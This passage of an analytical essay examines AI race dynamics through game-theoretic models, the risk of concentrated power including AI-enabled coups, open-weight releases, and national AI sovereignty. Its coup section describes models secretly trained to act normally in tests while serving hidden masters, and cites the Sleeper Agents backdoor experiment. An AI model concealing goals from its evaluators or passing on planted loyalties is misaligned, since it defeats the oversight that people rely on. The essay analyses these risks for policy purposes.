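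Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The conclusion depends on how much a government values victory, which game theory cannot determine. Someone will rank "US races, China holds back" above mutual restraint if they expect American ASI to be controllable and to secure democracy permanently, but not if they expect it to escape control or start a war.

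Fear can also produce a race between governments that would both rather avoid one. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally catastrophic, so it builds ASI as the lower risk. China can reason in the same way, and each country then sees the other building ASI, as it feared.

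### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, which covers competition between development teams but not war. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

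A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can beat it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The follower would then win, and its AI would work with probability s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. So the follower will cut its safety and overtake only if

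s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose safety of up to D/e, with a maximum of 1, before the follower would take the risk of overtaking. Suppose D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, and the leader chooses 0.4. The follower could win with safety just under 0.2, or stand aside and get 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with safety of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for standing aside, so it would overtake.

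| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety, lead of 0.2 | Leader's safety, lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both sides of the argument can use this result, because a larger lead makes the leader safer, as Amodei says, while a stronger belief that the rival must not win makes it less safe, as his critics say. With a lead of 0.2, raising this enmity from 0.25 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. If a campaign for American leadership doubled both the lead and the enmity, safety would not change.

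The derivation uses only the follower's enmity. The follower gambles because it cannot bear to lose, and the leader has to cut corners because the follower is willing to gamble. If the United States leads, the most important factor in this model is how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei wrote in 2024 of using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That language gives Chinese leaders a reason to fear losing, even if it may reassure Americans.

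The model is deliberately simple. Teams choose once and cannot react to each other afterwards, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, some safety work slows development less than that, and some improves products, because customers want AI models that follow instructions. The formula shows the direction of competitive pressure if safety does slow developers down, but it doesn't show what they have actually done under competition.

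### A prize for one and a danger for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the pressure to race. Gan models three competing American developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each developer devotes half of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

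Danger comes from using a powerful AI system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level knowing more about safety, but it also leaves them exposed to the dangers of that level for longer.

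The race comes from how a developer weighs one more month of delay. Suppose that if all three developers waited a month, the industry's total hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the period) would fall by 3 percentage points. Under a common rule, they all wait together. The delay is clearly worth it, because they lose only the cost of receiving their profits a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%.

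A developer deciding alone faces a different calculation.

1. Its own delay reduces only its third of the danger, so it gains 1% instead of 3%.
2. It pays the same 0.25% for waiting.
3. It also falls behind in the contest for commercial leadership, which costs it another 2.5%.

A racing developer weighing a one-month delay compares a gain of 1% with a loss of 2.75% and keeps going. It would accept the delay only if the month reduced the industry's hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction that justifies delay under a rule shared by all developers. Competition matters a good deal here because a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. But if every developer waits, one of them still wins the prize, so the industry as a whole doesn't lose it.

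| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row is the pace that would maximise the three companies' joint payoff. It leaves out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe and gains from better AI. So in this model, the companies would choose to take nearly four times as long out of self-interest alone if one rule could bind them all at once.

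Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction under a common rule. The two rivals are still dangerous, and a catastrophe at either one also destroys the careful developer.

Safety spending reduces the risk much less when developers race than when they follow a common rule. When Gan has every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racing developers respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk falls to 4.1%.

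### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% figure is an assumption, not an estimate of the danger from real AI companies. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the model's other settings to match it. When Gan assumes 25% instead, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, so coordination still removes most of the danger. But the prize matters less. Removing it while leaving the shared hazard in place closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the 75% case. These shares also depend on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, they are 44% and 65%.

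Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, and then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. Under some conditions no answer exists:

- the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months
- the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%
- a 12-month pause at the start would still leave the probability above about 49%
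- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having models in use, as opposed to training stronger ones

Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, below the second limit. Gan replies that those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and that someone who does assume one should give a higher figure. This is reasonable, but it means that the precise account of why developers race applies only to people with a fairly pessimistic view of a fast takeoff. Developers still race below the limit, because those who see little danger go faster than the assumed pace even without a prize.

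The common rule's 69 months depend on another bold assumption, that compute keeps doubling every six months. Compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, which is why 0.06% of it is enough to finish. Investors seem unlikely to pay for so many chips if developers had almost stopped using them to improve their models, unless customer demand were very strong.

The case for delay also assumes that researchers learn something useful in the extra time. If safety knowledge does not grow in Gan's model, delay only adds months of exposure, and racing developers would not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to. Amodei makes the same assumption when he proposes using six months of a lead for safety work. People who think safety research can progress only on the most advanced models will doubt both proposals.

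### Whether rivals can hold each other back

The developers in Gan's model each choose a pace and keep to it, so none of them can offer to stay slow on the condition that the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

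Whether the firms race depends on how large the risk is. In one example, a firm's profits grow by 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrink by 1 for each unit of its rival's, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If one firm slows while the other races, the slower firm gives up profit growth of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. The outcome therefore depends on whether the risk is below 0.5, between 0.5 and 1, or above 1.

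| Disaster rate during a race | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race, because each earns more that way |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Keep pace with safety; an all-out race cannot last |

At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would earn more if neither raced. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does slightly better by racing too (0.345 against 0.340, for each unit of its initial profit). The companies, the technology and the danger are the same in both outcomes, so the firms' expectations decide whether they race. This gives some formal support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about rhetoric, because in the middle range, convincing a company that its rival will never slow down can be enough to start a race.

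Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model, because each firm wants to survive. That is encouraging only if the firms see the danger correctly and start cooperating in time. If capability is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for safety to catch up is no longer worthwhile for the leader, so it keeps racing. The firms also count only their own lost profits from a disaster, so racing could make sense to a company even when the public would much rather it didn't race.

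Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which a rival cannot see it. A firm can use the delay to speed up unnoticed and build a lead that lasts even after the rival responds. In the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. An independent evaluator who works inside a developer and reports on its unreleased models would shorten the time they stay hidden.

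Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table below shows the results of their formulas with maximum enmity and capabilities that vary between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
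| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. A leader who learns that a rival is close cuts its precautions, and nobody can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information lets each firm hold back on the condition that the other does too. AI companies release new systems every few weeks and have plenty of time to react, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. Armstrong's could still describe the end of a race, when a company learns that its rival is weeks from finishing and thinks there will be no second chance.

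Sharing research would go further than sharing news about it. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because its findings would advance everyone's models. Gan admits that real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. An American who worries mainly about China will see that foreign access as a reason against sharing research.

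These models also differ on what one company can do alone. In Gan's main case, rivals do not react to a small amount of restraint. In other cases, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the company's value, and speed up if it is small. The result is more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where a company that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead competitors to slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work. The commitment must be convincing, and a promise that the company can drop when a rival catches up is only a weak commitment.

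### The number of developers

In most of these models, more developers make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Each new developer is another rival to take the prize from, and each existing one feels responsible for a smaller part of the total danger. In this version of the model, adding a developer does not by itself make the technology more dangerous. When Gan lets each developer add its own danger, the risk still rises with the number of developers in every case tested, even though each developer sometimes goes more slowly.

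Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, each company spends a larger share on speed. They also find that above a critical number, companies race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how an AI executive can sincerely warn about the technology while spending billions on it, although an executive who simply wanted to sell more of it could issue the same warnings.

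The effect of policies such as limits on compute also depends on the critical number. Giving each company more resources raises the danger when there are more companies than this number, but lowers it when there are fewer, because companies then have room to spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting chips could therefore make a small group of developers less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues find one exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer, and it applies only when the danger is already small. If each team knows only its own capability, and cutting corners on safety helps very little, more teams can reduce the risk. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With capabilities between 0 and 10 and maximum enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

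According to the models, then, having fewer developers, or merging them, would be safer in the dangerous cases. This conflicts with the fear that too few companies already hold too much power, a harm that none of the models includes. Merging the American companies would also leave the Chinese ones in the race.

### Whether it matters who wins

A supporter of democratic leadership can fairly object that these models treat all winners alike. Gan's prize is the same whichever company gets it, and Fudenberg and Koh count only profits. Armstrong's teams care who wins, but the model counts any AI that doesn't cause a disaster as a complete success, including one that perfectly obeys a dictator. If democracies can correct a developer and dictatorships cannot, the models leave out the best reason to want democracies to lead.

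Katzke and Futerman reply that racing weakens the accountability that makes a democratic winner preferable. A government racing to build ASI would have to work quickly and in secret, without public input, and the few people in charge of the ASI would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) similarly claims that who controls AGI might matter less than how the contenders fight for control. This reply is strong against a secret government project like the one that built the atomic bomb, but weaker against companies that sell their models openly and operate under disclosure laws, though competition gives these companies a reason to resist stricter laws.

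In Armstrong's model, when the two teams know each other's capability, the more capable one always wins, however hostile they are to each other. Caring more about who wins therefore doesn't change the outcome, and only leads the winner to take fewer safety precautions. Measures that widen the lead, such as chip controls, can still help the preferred side, but only to the extent that they don't also make the other side more desperate.

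Neither reply shows that the winner is unimportant, so the two concerns have to be weighed against each other. Gan's figures can illustrate how, although Gan's model has no foreign rival. Count a safe AI in accountable hands as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a safe AI in unaccountable hands as v. Suppose racing guarantees an accountable winner, while going slowly leaves an even chance that the unaccountable side wins. If the risk of catastrophe is 75% from racing and 5.8% from going slowly, racing is worth 0.25 and going slowly is worth 0.942 × (0.5 + 0.5v). Racing is then better only if v is below about −0.47, so that a safe AI in unaccountable hands would be considerably worse than the catastrophe. In the scenario where the risk is 25% from racing and 3.8% from going slowly, racing is better whenever v is below about 0.56, and many people who value democracy would put v lower than that.

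## The case that concentration is dangerous wherever it sits

That comparison depends on an accountable winner staying accountable after winning. People who worry about concentration itself doubt this, even when the winner is American. If AI can replace soldiers who might refuse an order, as Amodei fears, and employees who might talk to a reporter, checks on power weaken in the United States as well as in China.

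The heads of two leading developers say they share the worry. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's Sam Altman (2026) promised that the company would resist letting AI consolidate power "in the hands of the few", and wrote that AI developers should not make the key decisions alone. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei told CBS much the same in November 2025. But each man favours a remedy that his company can accept. Altman wants to make AI as widely available as possible, which is also how OpenAI makes money, while Amodei's critics think the rules he wants would shield Anthropic from cheaper rivals.

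### Power over rules

A company that supplies something essential can end up making rules for everyone who needs it. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, makes this argument about AI in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026). As hospitals, schools and ministries come to rely on a few models, the companies' decisions about design, price and access have public consequences, though no public body makes them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance. Marciniak does not think size is wrong in itself, and locates the greatest danger where four conditions coincide:

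- people need the service to take part in economic or social life
- the supplier is hard to replace
- the supplier makes its decisions out of sight
- nobody affected can get a decision properly reviewed

An episode from 2026 meets some of these conditions. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make. The policy hid the degraded answers from users, and the researchers had no right to a review, so they could only hope that public criticism would work. But Anthropic was not especially hard to replace, since OpenAI had a model about as good. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which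 build on other companies' models and would suffer from such a policy.

Customers can respond by looking for suppliers who cannot cut them off. Anthropic's restrictions and the US government's June order against the company came within two weeks of each other, and Ng (2026, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*) thinks they sped up that search among businesses and governments.

Companies also try to influence the laws that govern them. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump and can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. Spending on this scale doesn't prove that the companies get the influence they want, and Anthropic had so far failed to win the federal testing law it asked for.

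Fortunato thinks AI differs from earlier industries, whose dominant firms mostly left the rules of the market to public authorities. That difference is doubtful, because well over a century ago American railway companies were lobbying for regulation that suited them. But AI developers can also put a rule inside the product that influences how users answer a political question, such as one about Taiwan. This does seem new, since the railways' power over farmers lay in matters such as the price of carrying wheat.

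### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a handful of people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Some past coups failed because the people ordered to carry them out refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

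The simplest way around such refusals is to replace the people who might refuse. A president could gradually hand the work of soldiers, police and officials to AI systems that obey the president personally. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation. The danger depends on what the systems do when an order is illegal. If their designers build them only to follow the chain of command, they will obey a president who orders them to close the legislature.

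A developer's leaders could also secretly train a model to behave normally in every test but serve them when it mattered, then sell it to an army or a ministry that did not know about the hidden loyalty. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually without further action from the people who planted it. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But responding to a stated year is far simpler than recognising opportunities to serve someone in situations nobody foresaw.

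The remaining route is exclusive access. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than any human team, and only five executives can use it without supervision. They could gather influence, money and other people's secrets for months before anyone else had a comparable tool. This would require the company's model to be far ahead of everyone else's. Rapid self-improvement would create such a lead, but at the present pace of progress, rivals would catch up before the executives got very far.

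Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties, to enforce rules on what anyone, including their own leaders, may ask a model to do, and to share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that a plotter would have to plant the same loyalty in several companies' models.

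This forecast assumes that the AI does what the plotters want, whereas many people who worry about AI expect that nobody will be able to control it. The two fears are connected. In an online discussion of the coup report, one commenter points out that plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the seizure of power, with few humans available to keep it in check. That would give a system with its own aims a very good opportunity to pursue them.

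### Employees who could object

The same problem could arise inside the companies. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expect that by March 2028 AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers may do a significant fraction of its research. They write that people must stay in charge and that automating everything would be dangerous. But AI is much cheaper than an engineer for many tasks, and a company that, on principle, kept its engineers could fall behind one that replaced them.

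Employees have changed what technology companies do. In 2018 several thousand people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In July 2026 employees of frontier developers organised a public call for the government to help slow development.

Wrongdoing is usually harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If five people know, it is about 10%. The true figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, and a frightened or loyal team of 200 can keep quiet. But automating 195 of the 200 jobs would still remove most of the chances for someone to object.

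Staff do not always use their power to make the boss more accountable, though. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose job was to supervise Altman, dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and this pressure brought him back within five days.

AI could also improve internal oversight. A company could have thousands of copies of a model read its records and report anything suspicious, which would be too expensive to do with human compliance staff. Whether this helps depends on who instructs the copies and who receives their reports. If the chief executive controls both, the copies are no more independent than the systems they audit.

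### Observed power and predicted takeovers

The evidence that some companies have market power is good, but it is strongest for chips and weakest for models. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia took 83% of the money spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that those three, Meta and Oracle together own 71%. A different company takes the lead in models every few weeks, and customers can download a model a few months behind the best. Customers therefore have the most choice among models, which are where values are embedded.

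Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup. The case for expecting one rests on the history of coups, on laboratory results such as the planted security flaws, and on predictions about how capable AI will become. Stead and Hobbs set a demanding standard for "extreme concentration": AI must help a small group gain power, the group must use it to disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Today's market shares are at most the beginnings of that.

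AT&T's monopoly on American telephone service lasted for decades without threatening the constitution. A president could stage a coup without owning an AI company, using AI bought on the market. More useful warning signs than market concentration would be inside institutions, such as how many people can instruct the strongest models without supervision, or whether a military system refuses illegal orders.

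A dispute in early 2026 shows how awkward the choice can be. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs call the conflict a "warning shot". People worried about corporate power will object that an unelected executive was limiting what an elected government could do, but those worried about coups will be glad that he could, because a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks left if machines replace soldiers.

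### Publishing the weights

The most popular remedy is to give more people the models. In July 2026, some American officials called for restrictions on Chinese models in response to Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model. The technology industry replied with an open letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights let customers leave a supplier, keep their own data and adapt a model to their needs. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It asks policymakers to widen access to compute, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

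Nvidia and Meta signed early. Google and OpenAI joined after initially holding back, while Anthropic declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Signing required little sacrifice from some companies. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out the servers. OpenAI's strongest models remain closed, although it released two smaller open-weight ones in 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports.

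Open weights are a good remedy for the power of suppliers. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides about price, access or acceptable questions. But this protection covers only models already released, because the developer can keep the next one closed. Meta and Alibaba both became known for open weights, but the best model each had in June was closed. Open weights are much weaker protection against a coup by people with exclusive access to a model, because they would not publish the model they were using.

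The main objection is that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to retrain the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model so that it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

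They reply that defenders need strong models too, and a case from July supports them. OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face then used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack because Claude's guardrails hindered the analysis. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* concludes that Anthropic would like others to disarm while it stays armed. A closed developer could also meet this need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, but those defenders would then depend on the developer's permission.

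Anthropic published Amodei's answer to the letter. He denied wanting a ban, called harmless open-weight models a public good, and agreed that they strengthen competition for some uses. But he doubted that openness favours defenders in every field. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He would therefore require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

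Testing is a sensible way to settle the disagreement, provided the testers assume that someone will remove the safeguards. But if the tests one day show that the strongest models are too dangerous to publish, open release will stop working as a remedy at the frontier, where concentration matters most.

Critics on the left think the letter barely touches concentration. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that open weights are not the same as open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source developer must also release the complete training code and detailed information about the training data, which most open-weight developers withhold. The public gets a corporate product without any share in its ownership or any say in how institutions use it. The model also still needs chips and data centres, which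 are supplied mainly by Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which signed the letter.

Amodei, who takes the opposite side, agrees with part of this. Fortune (2026) reports his view that AI naturally concentrates economic power because of the compute it needs, and that open models only partly address the problem for the same reason. A defender of the letter can answer that renting a server creates less dependence than renting a model, because a customer can move a downloaded model to another cloud without changing its answers. That is a real gain, but the owners of the infrastructure stay as rich as before. Public ownership would go further, but it would also give the government direct control of the most capable systems, and the coup argument applies equally to presidents and chief executives.

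### Public research and competition law

Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough compute and access to the best models for scientists to work at the frontier without joining a closed company. He points to the internet as a precedent, since it grew on protocols that no company owned. He argues that safety comes from letting many capable people find mistakes.

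The obvious difficulty is money. Konwinski himself says that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies. He hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that those companies overlook. Marciniak has the more attainable goal of enabling universities to test the companies' claims independently. Even this is hard, since the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, relied partly on computing that Nvidia and Microsoft donated. A commons that did reach the frontier would also be one more competitor with a reason to hurry.

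Competition authorities could act on the companies directly by blocking mergers, investigating partnerships between cloud companies and developers, or requiring a dominant supplier to let customers take their data and software elsewhere. Marciniak considers this enforcement necessary but insufficient. Several apparently rival models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so a market can look competitive when it isn't. People also need ways to have a decision reviewed when they cannot leave.

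The most serious objection to any remedy that adds developers is that more competition could intensify racing. In Gan's model, though, going beyond three developers raises the chance of catastrophe only modestly, and someone who trusts that result could accept the added risk in order to spread power. Giving courts, legislators and outside researchers more access to the existing developers could also spread power without adding new ones.

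Competition law also limits what developers can do about racing. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei has therefore asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which his critics see as a confession.

### The cartel charge

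The American Conservative argues that "pacing the frontier", Amodei's phrase for slowing the most advanced development, would create a cartel. Racing costs the leading companies enormous sums, and an agreed slowdown would let them spend less without fear of being overtaken. The article compares this with a plan that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Trade associations would have kept prices up with the government's help, and a version of the plan became the National Recovery Administration. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* instead draws a comparison with makers of patented drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic can enter the market.

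Gan's common rule does resemble a cartel. It sets the pace that maximises the companies' joint payoff, and economists describe a cartel in almost the same words. Both also need monitoring, because each member gains by cheating. The American Conservative notes that railway cartels lobbied for published rates, which stopped members from quietly offering discounts. It argues that Amodei's wish to verify that developers keep their safety commitments has the same purpose. But a sincere safety agreement would need the same inspections, so we can't infer the companies' motives from them.

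A better test is how the agreement treats competitors outside it, because a cartel works only if it can keep them out or bring them in. The testing proposals that Amodei endorses would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. If a rule stopped the leaders from advancing but left everyone else free to continue, a challenger four months behind could catch up in about four months. Customers would then have more suppliers of similar quality, and prices would probably fall. This is a strong argument against the claim that slowing the frontier must protect the companies already there.

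The exemption works less well once the challenger reaches the threshold and has to pass the same tests. A testing programme that costs $20 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Legislators could reduce this burden by funding the tests publicly. The exemption could also shrink over time, since the companies with the most lobbyists will lobby whenever a legislature revises the threshold.

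The charge is stronger against Amodei's chip controls and his crackdown on distillation. Even if his security reasons for them are good, they would leave customers with somewhat less competition from cheap Chinese models, whether or not anyone paces frontier development.

It also matters who writes the limits. Under the National Recovery Administration, industries largely drafted their own codes, and the danger of a cartel would be greatest if AI developers did the same. Amodei considers regulating every American frontier developer the most effective method. Regulation would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement. But an agency that can block any release has power over all the developers at once. People who fear officials as much as executives would want courts to be able to overrule the agency, and would want it to be independent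 of a president who might use it against a developer that had refused an order.

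## The case for countries that have no frontier developer

American courts and legislators could do much to restrain American developers, but they would act on behalf of Americans. Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. They can't vote for the officials who oversee the developers, and they have no easy way to challenge the values in the systems they use. People who find this unacceptable think their countries need to build their own AI, or at least gain enough bargaining power to set terms for the countries that do.

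Margrethe Vestager, a former EU competition commissioner, said in September 2026, "We cannot allow Europe to become a playground for foreign powers." She was promoting *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which she wrote with the economists Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer and others, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). Some Europeans also care about the models' output. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called for European models "aligned with European values and regulations" in its *RAISE the bar submission*.

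A national model gives power to a government or a local company, and citizens gain only if they can hold that government or company to account. The United Arab Emirates has its own family of models, Falcon, but Emiratis cannot vote out the rulers who paid for it. For anyone who wants citizens to be able to challenge those who control AI, the case for AI sovereignty is therefore much stronger in Denmark than in the UAE.

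### Losing access

A developer can choose who gets a model. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, everyone else had to rely on those partners to fix the programs they used. Firefox users benefited from such fixes, but the partners probably would not fix a tax system written for one country's revenue service.

Under Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership, a firm in Singapore with Singaporean staff and customers would lose access to Claude if a Chinese investor bought 51% of the firm.

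The developer's home government can intervene too. The June order against Anthropic arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also applied to citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

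Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies about a week before it relaxed the remaining controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only that it should not help hostile hackers, but a Brazilian had no right to be told whether anything else had changed.

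That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release, the first such request to an American company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). At first only about 20 companies could use the model, all with the government's approval (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The administration lifted the limits in early July after government tests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had complied with the request but objected to making such a process the long-term default, the German broadcaster DW reported.

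Both episodes ended within three weeks, and older models kept working, so few foreigners can have suffered much. European officials worry more about a longer interruption to AI services that their hospitals or banks have come to depend on. In an action plan on 7 July, the European Commission complained that developers and foreign governments often restrict access without explaining their criteria. It promised contingency measures in case someone cuts off Europe's access, and a scheme by the end of the year for deciding which Europeans should get advanced models for cybersecurity. But it proposed no new law, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

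Britain has no frontier developer either, but its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Technical expertise can therefore give a government some inside knowledge at a modest price, though it didn't spare British users from the June order.

### The Medicare breach

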